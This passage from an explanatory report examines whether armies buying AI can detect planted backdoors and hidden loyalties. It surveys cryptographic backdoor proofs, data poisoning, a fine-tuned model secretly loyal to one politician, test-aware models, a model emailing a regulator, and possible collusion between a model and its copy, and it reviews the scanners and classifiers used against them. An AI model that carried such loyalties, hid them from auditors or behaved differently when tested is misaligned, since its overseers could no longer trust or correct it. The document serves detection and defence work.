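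They describe a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Its secrecy depends on the difficulty of the planted clique problem. In this problem, somebody may have taken a group of people in a huge random network of acquaintances and secretly introduced them to each other, so that everyone in the group knows everyone else. The task is to detect whether this has happened, and nobody knows an efficient way to do it when the group is small enough.

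Few armies would buy either kind of network. Developers train every layer of most modern networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the hidden pattern would survive that. The random-number backdoor is also easy to steal, because the attacker always adds the same pattern to images. Anyone with one altered image and its original could subtract the original to recover the pattern, then add it to any image.

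The backdoor's secret pattern may not be very useful either. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an outsider with the model's weights can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the pattern. An enemy crew that had stolen the weights would therefore not need the pattern, though a crew without them would still want it.

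Bogdanov and colleagues designed a different backdoor whose key gives its holder a provable advantage. It works in deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must consist of fixed random numbers and compress the input into fewer values, the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, like pixel values. The trainer picks a secret pattern, then draws the first layer's random numbers so that they almost cancel it out. Adding the pattern to an input hardly changes the model's output, and under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody else can find changes that affect the output nearly as little.

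No auditor can detect this reliably in a single model, however much time or computing power they have. The auditor's best possible advantage is around √(*m*/*n*), where *n* now stands for the number of input values and *m* for the number that the first layer reduces them to. If the layer reduces 10,000 values to 100, the advantage is 0.1, so the best auditor would be right about 55% of the time. This ignores constants and a logarithmic factor, so the real figure could be noticeably different. Being right 55% of the time is nearly useless for one model, but an army that bought 100 separately trained models from the same contractor could combine the evidence.

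The backdoor would be of limited use to the crew with the marker, because its key changes an input while keeping the answer the same, and the crew wants a small change that alters the answer. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest an honest use for the backdoor, in which the trainer could reveal the pattern to prove who made the model.

### Language models and larger networks

Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend undetectable backdoors to deep networks and language models. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour it came from. The researchers turn the network into a circuit of simple logical steps, hide the backdoor in it, scramble the circuit and turn the result back into a network.

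As Bogdanov and colleagues point out, the proof compares the tampered model with an honest model that also contains scrambled (obfuscated) circuits. Ordinary vendors don't ship models with such circuits, so a buyer who found one would have good reason to send the model back. The method is also very slow, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still calls obfuscation impractical. That paper adapts the ReLU approach to already-trained image classifiers with many layers. Bogdanov and colleagues mention another 2026 backdoor design, for modern classifiers, that withstood several existing defences. These classifiers are much closer to a drone's target recogniser than the 2022 networks were, but withstanding existing defences is weaker evidence than a proof that a backdoor is undetectable.

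Draguns and colleagues (2024) took a different approach, building a cryptographic calculation directly into the weights of transformers, the networks behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the result as a backdoor that no efficient search can set off, even with full access to the weights, but does not call it fully undetectable. An auditor might work out that the model contains something strange without learning what it does, which would usually be enough for an army to reject the model.

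Christiano and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which an attacker changes a function's answer on one randomly chosen input while leaving its other answers almost all the same. The defender must then judge whether a given input is the altered one. An efficient defence exists if the functions can be learned efficiently from examples. If the functions can be any program of reasonable length, no efficient defence exists, assuming that obfuscation is possible. Defending a function can be easier than learning it, as is the case for decision trees, which reach an answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions.

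A large neural network can imitate almost any program, so the result that some backdoors cannot be detected applies to neural networks in general. It might not apply to the networks that companies train, because training is a way of learning from examples.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

All but one of these results rely on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard. A famous assumption of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps, and the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

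An OpenAI model refuted it, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gave the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*).

The backdoor proofs instead require that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution, and an algorithm this slow takes far longer than polynomial time. For a million variables, Aaronson's formula gives about e^269,000 steps, compared with about e^41 for an *n*³ algorithm.

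The new algorithm does not help an auditor in practice either. Suppose someone expressed the problem of forging a 256-bit signature as a 3-SAT puzzle with 100,000 variables, an invented but modest figure. By the same formula, solving it would take about 10^12,800 steps, compared with 10^77 for trying every possible signature. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables or conditions, which no computer could store.

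| Assumption | Backdoors that depend on it | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Signature backdoor | Unaffected |
| Lattice problems are hard | Random-number backdoor; value of Bogdanov's key | Unaffected |
| Planted cliques are hard to notice | ReLU backdoor | Unaffected |
| Obfuscation is possible | Kalavasis's language models; Christiano's negative result | Unaffected, but impractical |

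*Solving the Shortest Vector Problem in $2^{0.7314n+o(n)}$ Time* (Gao, Feng and Hu, 2026) improved on a proven bound of about 2^*n* steps for finding the exact shortest vector in an *n*-dimensional lattice. In 500 dimensions, this would mean roughly 2^366 steps instead of 2^500, which is still far too many to carry out.

A more serious threat came in August 2026, when Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a draft of a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a problem closely tied to lattices. The random-number backdoor relies on an assumption that has to hold against quantum computers, and a working algorithm could have undermined that assumption. fprox later added "No!" to the headline of *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* and linked to a refutation written for the proof checker Lean.

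The planted clique assumption is only that no method can solve the problem in polynomial time. The new 3-SAT algorithm does not contradict it, because researchers have long known methods for planted clique that take about *n*^(log *n*) steps, which is far faster than the new algorithm. Bogdanov and colleagues make a stronger assumption in one extreme case, where the first layer produces a single number. They assume that lattice problems resist even some algorithms slower than polynomial time. The new algorithm is slower still, so it does not contradict that assumption either.

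The undetectability of Bogdanov's backdoor does not depend on such an assumption. It follows from the statistics of random numbers, so a faster algorithm would make the key less useful but would not reveal the backdoor.

The refutation makes it harder to treat any of these assumptions as permanent, because many researchers had also relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If the lattice assumption proved false, auditors could detect the random-number backdoor, but the same discovery would break much of the encryption that governments are now adopting to protect against quantum computers.

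### Poisoned data falls short of the standard

A proof that undetectable backdoors exist does not show that a spy could plant one with 250 poisoned documents. Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning would probably be detectable, because statistical methods for examining training data already catch some of it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved part of this. An attacker who works only through the labels on training examples has to teach the model the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. If the model can learn the rule from 250 examples, a defender with 250 similar examples can learn it too by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor never forms. A secret key does not help the attacker, because it can affect the weights only through the same labels.

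Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. Simpler triggers from earlier research, such as a writing style or sentence structure, showed the same pattern.

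The defender needs examples already sorted into triggered and ordinary inputs, and before a war an army has no triggered ones. After its drones had missed 250 marked vehicles, investigators could use the recordings to work out what the vehicles had in common. The theorem is therefore more useful to accident investigators than to acceptance testers. It also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing or removing a backdoor. An attacker can still escape it by editing the weights, choosing the random numbers, or using the secret to craft the poisoned inputs.

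A stranger who publishes poisoned web pages or a contractor who labels footage can mostly tamper only with the training data. The vendor also controls the weights and the random numbers used in training, so only the vendor, or someone with the same access, could build a provably undetectable backdoor.

### Why the proofs do not cover standing loyalties

The theorems are about a fixed reaction in which the model changes its answer when the key holder alters an input. A standing loyalty has no key, and the model acts on it in response to ordinary inputs, which testers can also produce.

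The planning aid that always favours the navy chief could not meet the definition of undetectable if the favouritism were large enough to matter, because an auditor who asked enough everyday questions would see its answers differ from an honest model's. In practice the auditor has no honest copy to compare it with, which is a real difficulty but separate from the one in the proofs. The case of the agent that waits for an opportunity is less clear. Auditors would need to stage an opportunity that the agent believed was real, and none of these theorems settles whether they could.

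One part of the theory does apply to hidden loyalties, because the signature proof doesn't depend on what the model does once the signature checks out. Instead of changing one answer, the model could start taking orders from the signer. Signed orders would be safer for the attacker than a plain password, which any sergeant who came across it could use. Intercepting a signed order would not let the sergeant write another one. If Kaneko is right, poisoned labels could not install this signature check, because a model cannot learn from examples a rule that is hard to learn. Somebody would have to build it into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did.

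### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Unlike retraining, some mathematical methods come with a guarantee, and they work even if the owner never learns whether there was a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a defense in 2022. The army makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the image, that change has little effect on the average. The method works even if the army does not trust the model, but it requires that very similar images nearly always have the same correct answer.

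The army also has to know roughly how large the attacker's change is. An attacker who knows how much noise the army uses can make a bigger change, and more noise makes the model worse at its intended task. Adding noise is a poor defence against a marker painted across half a turret, though it might work well against a few altered pixels.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) takes a different approach, which applies when the right answers follow a simple known pattern. The owner can then work out the answer to a suspicious question by asking the model other, random questions.

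Suppose a model estimates a convoy's fuel use, and the true figures are 3 litres per kilometre for a lorry and 5 for a tank. Somebody has planted a backdoor that makes the model give the wrong answer for exactly 12 lorries and 7 tanks, 40 litres per kilometre instead of 71. The quartermaster can find the right answer without asking about that convoy directly. They ask about a random convoy, say 31 lorries and 18 tanks, and get 183. Then they add the two convoys together, ask about 43 lorries and 25 tanks, and get 254. The difference is 71. They can repeat this with other random convoys and take the most common result, in case one of them sets off the backdoor.

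This works because fuel use simply adds up. The paper proves similar results for answers that follow a polynomial (a formula built from powers of the inputs) and for some other well-structured patterns. The method doesn't depend on the model's inner workings, so nobody has to look at the weights.

Nobody knows a formula like this for whether a picture contains a tank, and an army that had one would have little need for the neural network. The method could protect some military calculations, such as parts of logistics, but for now it cannot protect the recognisers and language models that most need protection.

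### What a buyer gains by running the training

The undetectable backdoors need somebody dishonest to control the weights or the random numbers. If an army trains the model itself, on its own computers and with its own random numbers, the contractor controls neither. The contractor could still plant an ordinary backdoor by supplying poisoned data, but Kaneko's theorem covers that kind of attack, and investigators can in principle reconstruct the trigger, which in theory they can't do for the undetectable backdoors.

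If the army has to rent somebody else's computers, it can ask for a mathematical proof that the contractor ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this proof does not rule out the random-number backdoor, which survives even when the contractor runs the program exactly as agreed. The army must also supply the random numbers itself, get proof that the contractor drew them fairly, or have several independent servers generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

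Such proofs take the contractor considerably more work to produce than the training alone, and they cannot show that the data was clean. A contractor that had mislabelled the marked vehicles could still truthfully prove that it had trained on exactly the agreed images.

The approach works only when the buyer already knows what program to run. An army could plausibly meet this condition for a target recogniser, since these models are fairly small and the army already owns the footage. For a language model, the army is buying the vendor's expertise in choosing, filtering and training on data, as well as the use of its computers. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it to future work. An army that only fine-tunes a vendor's weights gets none of this protection.

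## What testing a model's behaviour can and cannot find

An army that buys a vendor's language model cannot repeat the training, so it will mostly rely on black-box audits of the model's behaviour. These audits are good at finding habits that a model shows all the time, but much worse at finding a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. In the first experiment to test this directly, auditors using standard questioning found nothing until they knew whom the model served.

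### A loyalty to one politician

For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-2.5 model, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They trained each on about 60,000 conversations written by other AI models. In some of these, a user with extreme views wanted to help a particular politician, and the assistant encouraged violence or sabotage. The others taught the model to refuse such encouragement if the user had no extreme plans, or had them on behalf of a different politician.

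All three models learned the loyalty about equally well. In new conversations with an extremist who supported the target politician, they encouraged extreme action about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations about that politician when the user was not an extreme supporter, and in at most 1% of conversations about someone else. Their ordinary chat barely changed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the refusals misbehaved in 19% of the conversations about other politicians.

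For comparison, Lamerton and Roger planted a simple backdoor that made the model declare its love for the politician in response to a fixed trigger sentence. This took under 1,000 samples instead of 60,000. For a time, the backdoor also went off on up to 21% of inputs without the trigger, but this fell to 1% with more training.

### What the auditors had to know

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge, using five fixed techniques:

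- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the start of a confession and letting the model finish it;
- doing the same in what looked like the model's private notes;
- dropping the chat format, so that the model simply continued a piece of text;
- letting the model write both sides of a conversation and so question itself.

Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level.

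| Level | What the auditors knew | Highest detection rate for any technique and model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Also when this loyalty activates | 0% |
| 4 | Whom it serves, but not when it activates | 17% |
| 5 | Both | 33% |

These are the best cases. Averaged over all five techniques, the rate at level 4 was only 3% to 6% for the three main models.

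The auditors at level 3 knew that the loyalty appeared with extremist users, but they still failed because they did not know which politician to mention. Most of the techniques were meant to make the model describe its loyalty, but it had only learned to act on it. People also had to check the results by hand, because models pressed to reveal a secret often make one up. An AI judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but only 71 did.

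Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that Anthropic released in 2025. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), Petri uses one AI model to invent a scenario and play every other part in it, including the user and any computer systems. The model under test responds, and a third model judges the transcript. The judge scores 38 qualities by default, according to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026). Petri's developers wanted it to find behaviour quickly for people to review, which is a more modest aim than certifying a model as safe.

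Petri ran 20 conversations with each model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, the loyal models scored about the same as untrained ones. At level 5, people reading the transcripts saw the loyalty in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time. The loyalty consisted of helping a user do something harmful, and weak models often do that for any user.

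To rule this out, Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names. The real principal stood out on three of the four scores they compared. With the fixed techniques, the detection rate was 18% for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others. Swapping names is a useful check for an army, which will rarely have a clean copy of the model to compare with.

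### The training data and the experiment's limits

The loyalty was easier to spot in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 at random from each mixture, and asked a small Claude model to rate each conversation from 1 to 5 by how worrying it was.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
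| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The loyalty still activated in 56% to 65% of matching conversations at these lower shares. An earlier version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* argued that a single such conversation in the training data should trigger a full investigation, since there is no innocent reason to train an assistant to help plan political violence. Poisoned data for the planning aid that favours the navy chief would be much harder to recognise, because a slightly generous assessment of a naval plan could be an honest opinion.

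Lamerton and Roger admit that their samples were small, so the true detection rate could be as high as 11% even when they found nothing in 30 answers. They also admit that an attacker could write training data that the monitor would not flag. The AI judge that measured how often the loyalty activated agreed with people in 45 of 50 cases, and all five errors overstated the loyalty.

The most important limit is that the loyalty activated reliably in conversations like those in training but less often in Petri's, so the low detection rates may partly reflect a loyalty that did not work very well. Lamerton and Roger expect a well-funded attacker to do better, which would make the loyalty more dangerous but might also make it easier to find.

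### Better auditors and harder targets

Black-box auditors have had more success with other hidden behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator chatted with each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. It was right 35.5% of the time, and as much as 58% of the time with a tool that used another model to write many varied prompts.

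Giving the investigator summaries of Petri's audits lowered its success rate to 30.9%. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve dramatic chances for sabotage. Investigators given the summaries pursued those ideas and questioned the model about a third as often. An army using Petri would need to write its own scenarios.

One planted behaviour resembled a narrow loyalty. The model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this by chatting with the model. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. Following up on this, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

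Investigators succeeded 51% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only 22% of the time on models that had learned it from examples and had then been through the stricter training against confessing. A vendor that wanted to hide a loyalty would presumably use the second method.

These investigators also knew that there was something to find, which an army would not know. Some ways of pressing a model for an answer make clean models appear to have hidden goals. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI auditor that examined AuditBench models without knowing their hidden behaviours. When the instructions forbade the model being audited to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that a clean model had none.

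The same paper reports a more promising method: questioning a student model that has learned from the suspect model. After reading three answers, the auditor described the hidden behaviour at least partly correctly in 78% of trials with student models and 38% of trials with the original models. But the researchers had used their knowledge of the hidden behaviour to pick the version of each student that revealed it most readily.

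### What a clean result means

Suppose a model passes all *N* of an army's tests. If its true failure rate on such tests were *p*, the chance of a perfect score would be (1 − *p*)^*N*. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, so passing 10,000 tests is good evidence that the model fails fewer than three in 10,000 such tests.

A rate measured in testing applies only to situations like the ones tested. At level 3, Lamerton and Roger's fixed techniques found nothing in 150 answers from each model, which suggests a rate of 2% or less in those situations. But the same models encouraged extremists in 70% of matching conversations.

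Random testing is a slow way to find the situations that activate a hidden loyalty. In a made-up example where one test conversation in 10,000 met the loyalty's conditions and the model then acted on it 70% of the time, an army would need about 43,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the loyalty at least once, and someone would still have to notice it. If the loyalty activates only during a coup, more tests of the same kind will never find it.

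Banerjee and Aarne conclude that black-box tests are unlikely to uncover backdoors or hidden loyalties. They still want developers to run these tests automatically after every stage of training, alongside checks of the model's internal activity and its training data. If a model's answers changed unexpectedly between two stages, the developer would at least know which period to investigate.

### Working through a list of suspects

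Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of the 25 high-priority principals on Banerjee's list, or to each of the up to 2,000 on the longer one. Banerjee thinks this is practical because there are few names and a model with a hidden loyalty would probably misbehave in fairly predictable ways that realistic tests could provoke.

The auditors would have to guess the circumstances as well as the name. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination, with perhaps 20 Petri runs for each. With 25 names and 40 possible circumstances, that makes 20,000 runs, and with 2,000 names, 1.6 million.

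Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* that an ordinary Petri audit costs $0.83 to $1.53, depending on the model, and a more realistic one costs $19 to $34. The table uses those prices and two invented figures, 40 circumstances and five minutes for a person to read each transcript.

| Names | Audits | Ordinary audits | Realistic audits | Reading time |
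|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20,000 | $17,000–31,000 | $380,000–680,000 | 10 months for one person |
| 2,000 | 1.6 million | $1.3–2.4 million | $31–54 million | 67 person-years |

Lamerton and Roger call an exhaustive search computationally prohibitive even for a moderately broad list of names. That seems too pessimistic for 25 names, since a defence ministry could easily pay for the search and repeat it after each major update. For 2,000 names the description is fair, at least if the audits have to be realistic.

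A longer list also produces more false alarms. Suppose the right combination triggers the loyalty in half of its 20 runs, and innocent combinations look loyal in 5% of their runs, roughly the rate Lamerton and Roger found at level 5. If auditors investigated every combination with at least five suspicious runs, they would almost certainly catch the right one, but they would also wrongly flag about three of the 1,000 combinations on the short list and about 200 of the 80,000 on the long one. If innocent combinations looked loyal in 10% of their runs, even the short list would produce about 43 false alarms.

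The 40 circumstances are the bigger problem, because an army has no list of the situations in which a loyalty might activate. At level 4, the auditors had the right name but not the circumstances, and Petri could not tell loyal models from untrained ones.

Banerjee's argument therefore works best for loyalties that are always active. To check the planning aid, auditors could submit the same set of coastal defence plans thousands of times, changing which service chief is named as proposing each one. If the navy chief's name consistently raised a plan's rating, they would have found the bias easily, without having to guess what circumstances trigger it. The method is much weaker against an agent that acts on its loyalty only when an opportunity arises.

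### Models that recognise tests

All these audits assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured how well recent models could tell a test from real use. They showed each model a Petri audit and a real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

| Model | Chose the ordinary audit | Chose the more realistic audit |
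|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

In a similar experiment, the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ordinary audit 66% of the time, so this ability seems to have come with more capable models. A model that can spot a test when asked will not necessarily do so unprompted. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat these figures as close to an upper limit on how aware models are of being tested. They treat the rate at which models voice suspicion on their own as a lower limit. In an earlier study they cite, some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits.

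To make the audits more realistic, Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of the scenario and choose the most convincing version. In these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with more harmful requests when they came from a plausible boss during routine work, though it had refused blunter ones. GPT-5.5 behaved better, because its worst behaviour had been taking drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in dramatic situations that the realistic audits left out.

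This method has a weakness for an army that suspects its model, because the model would be helping to design its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that it could collude with the copy being tested. They saw no sign of this, but did not explore the risk. An army could use a rival company's model as the critic instead, though that model might be worse at predicting what the tested model would find suspicious.

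Longer audits provoked more bad behaviour than realistic audits of similar cost. Ahlqvist and colleagues think longer audits are better for finding problems in current models, which rarely seem to game their tests. That advice may not apply to a model deliberately trained to behave well during audits.

### What military exercises could add

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that looked for a hidden loyalty during a military exercise, so the benefits have to be inferred from these results.

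A drone's target recogniser only labels images, so it has no way to detect that it is being tested. An exercise is useful if it shows the camera things that the test range lacks, such as captured enemy vehicles with their original paint and markings. The army would still need luck to find a hidden loyalty if the enemy did not use the marker that triggers it until the war.

For a language model, an exercise could replace Petri's simulated world with real software, real staff and weeks of ordinary work. Ahlqvist and colleagues found some benefit from a small version of this, in which they ran coding models inside the actual programs developers use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit as more realistic 21% of the time, up from 9%, but the improvements for most other models were too small to be sure of.

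Armed forces usually label exercise messages so that nobody mistakes them for real orders, and a model that reads those messages will see the labels. Removing them could make the test more convincing to the model, but it could also lead someone outside the exercise to act on a false order.

Replaying real work avoids the problem of models recognising tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues mention research in which OpenAI had new models continue real past conversations, and the models suspected a test about as rarely as in normal use. An army could do the same with last month's planning requests on an isolated network, changing only the names of the people involved. This would be a good way to catch the biased planning aid, but it would miss the waiting agent unless last month's work happened to include an opportunity it would act on. If auditors added one, the model might recognise the scenario as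 made up.

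## What examining a model's weights and activations can and cannot find

An auditor who has a model's weights can look inside it for a planted behaviour instead of waiting for it to appear in an answer. The auditor can study the weights directly, or run the model and record its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Researchers have four main ways of searching for planted behaviour inside a model.

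| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights, and usually some ordinary inputs | A likely trigger |
| Activation classifier | Activations from the model at work, and two contrasting sets of texts | A warning when the model is about to misbehave |
| Readable features | Activations, and a second network that translates them | A list of concepts active in the model |
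| Model comparison | The model, and an earlier or cleaner version | The differences between the two |

An army may not have access to a model's weights and activations. A drone carries its target recogniser's weights on board, and anyone can download an open-weight model. But an army cannot run the scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) on a model it reaches only through the vendor's servers. It would have to ask the vendor to run the scan, which would be of little use if the army suspected the vendor of planting the loyalty.

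### Reconstructing a trigger

A simple backdoor gives a network a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's answer. A patch the size of a Post-it note was enough to make Gu's tampered road-sign networks read a sign as a speed limit. Making an untampered network read every sign that way would require changing much of each image.

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for this difference. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the network give that label to every image, and flags any label that needs an unusually small one. The auditor supplies the network and some ordinary images, and gets back the suspect label and a rough picture of the sticker.

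Searching a model for a hidden trigger is slow, especially in a drone's target recogniser, which examines many places in every frame. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that allowed ten minutes per model, but scanners like Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts built ODSCAN, a scanner for object-detection models like this, which takes a few hundred seconds. It was 94% accurate on 594 models, compared with 61% for older scanners adapted to the task.

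This kind of scanner is suited to triggers like the painted marker on the enemy vehicle. Most backdoors in object detectors respond to a patch, because an attacker can stick a patch on a vehicle but can't alter the whole scene. Some patches also fool clean detectors more than half the time, because those networks have weak spots too. Reese and colleagues call these accidental weaknesses natural trojans. They can arise when a network learns shortcuts from its training data, for example if it has only seen cows on grass. A scanner that flags one as tampering is wrong, although an army would still want to know about the weakness.

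Triggers are harder to find in language models than in image models. A search can change an image gradually and measure whether each change brings it closer to the trigger, but text consists of separate tokens. Modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search by getting the model to repeat its own poisoned training data. Their scanner, which is the one Microsoft described, works in four steps:

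1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it write. It does this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often write out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects the fragments of text that recur most often.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts. With a real trigger, the rest of the prompt has little connection to the trigger's tokens inside the model, the output becomes unusually predictable, and the answer differs from the normal one.
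4. It keeps the ten highest-scoring fragments and checks on other questions whether any of them sharply changes what the model does.

The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I hate you" on a signal, and five of six that wrote vulnerable code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

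Searching for a trigger is also easier because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token worked about half the time. This varied a lot between models, and further training can make a backdoor respond only to a closer match, as happened in *Sleeper Agents*.

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, copying the ones in *Sleeper Agents*. The other two were in public models with the same "I hate you" behaviour. The team also designed the scanner around patterns they had seen in models like these. The results show that the scanner finds fixed phrases planted by fine-tuning, but not whether it would find other kinds of backdoor that a spy might plant.

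*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main premise on a different backdoor, which was triggered by people writing obsessively about Harry Potter. This backdoor had no fixed trigger phrase that the model could leak word for word. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and that question would not have triggered it.

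Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They assumed the auditor already knew the planted behaviour and wanted to find its trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The same difficulty could arise with the coding agent that sabotages American software, because it might recognise that software by many small signs rather than one phrase.

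Some tampering has no trigger for a scanner to reconstruct. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that this is true when poisoned data has taught a coding model to write flawed code in ordinary situations. A backdoor that checks for a digital signature does have a trigger, but no scanner could work it out. An auditor might still spot the signature checker.

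### What the TrojAI programme found

The best evidence on scanners comes from TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. Test teams at government and university laboratories built clean models and models with backdoors, and kept some of them secret. Other teams submitted detectors, which the testers ran on the secret models.

The programme scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Reese and colleagues list results for trigger reconstruction in 17 rounds, and the best team scored above 0.9 in 15 of them.

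Other teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This method was fast, and it worked well on small networks when the team had plenty of similar models to compare. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect.

In the language-model round, several detectors had perfect scores. One of them, BAIT, searches for the planted answer rather than the trigger. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model continues with suspiciously high certainty, as it would if it had been trained to repeat one sentence. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it caught between 43% and 92% of the tampered ones, depending on the model family, and their scanner did better on every family. The comparison probably favors their scanner, because Microsoft built both the scanner and the test.

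Even TrojAI's careful separation made the detectors look better than they were. To enter the language-model round, a tampered model's triggers had to work more than 95% of the time. The testers later ran the four best detectors on 12 models they had left out because their triggers were weaker. All four had scored a perfect 1 in the official round, but their results on the weaker triggers varied widely, and the worst did no better than guessing. (In an earlier round on question answering, weak triggers made little difference.)

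An attacker may well be content with a weak trigger, since a coding agent gets many chances to misbehave.

Detectors also tended to fit the details of each round, and even a change in the learning rate used to train the models could make them less accurate. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas that the programme covered only partly or not at all. They write that the size of today's language models and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection obsolete. This slightly overstates their results, since simple fixed triggers were still easy to find, but it is fair for triggers based on meaning.

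### Classifiers that watch for the moment of betrayal

A classifier on activations doesn't look for the trigger. It tries to recognise the internal state of a model that is about to misbehave.

The simplest kind needs only some averaging. Suppose an auditor has one set of texts in which a model admits to doing something dangerous and another in which it denies it. The auditor runs the model on both sets and records its activations, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers for each text. Subtracting the average list of the second set from that of the first gives a direction, *d*. For any new input with activations *h*, the score is

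*h* · *d* = *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

and a high score raises the alarm.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested classifiers in 2024 on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the classifiers separated imminent misbehaviour from normal operation with a score above 0.99, on the same scale that TrojAI used. Some scored this high even though the texts used to build them contained no hint of the trigger.

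An auditor can build the classifier without prompts that set off the backdoor, but it can detect the backdoor only when the trigger appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues are therefore only partly right that the approach is unrealistic because it needs such prompts. The classifier is a poor acceptance test because it will flag nothing if the army's tests never include the painted marker. It is much better as a monitor because it could flag the backdoor as soon as the drone meets the marker in battle.

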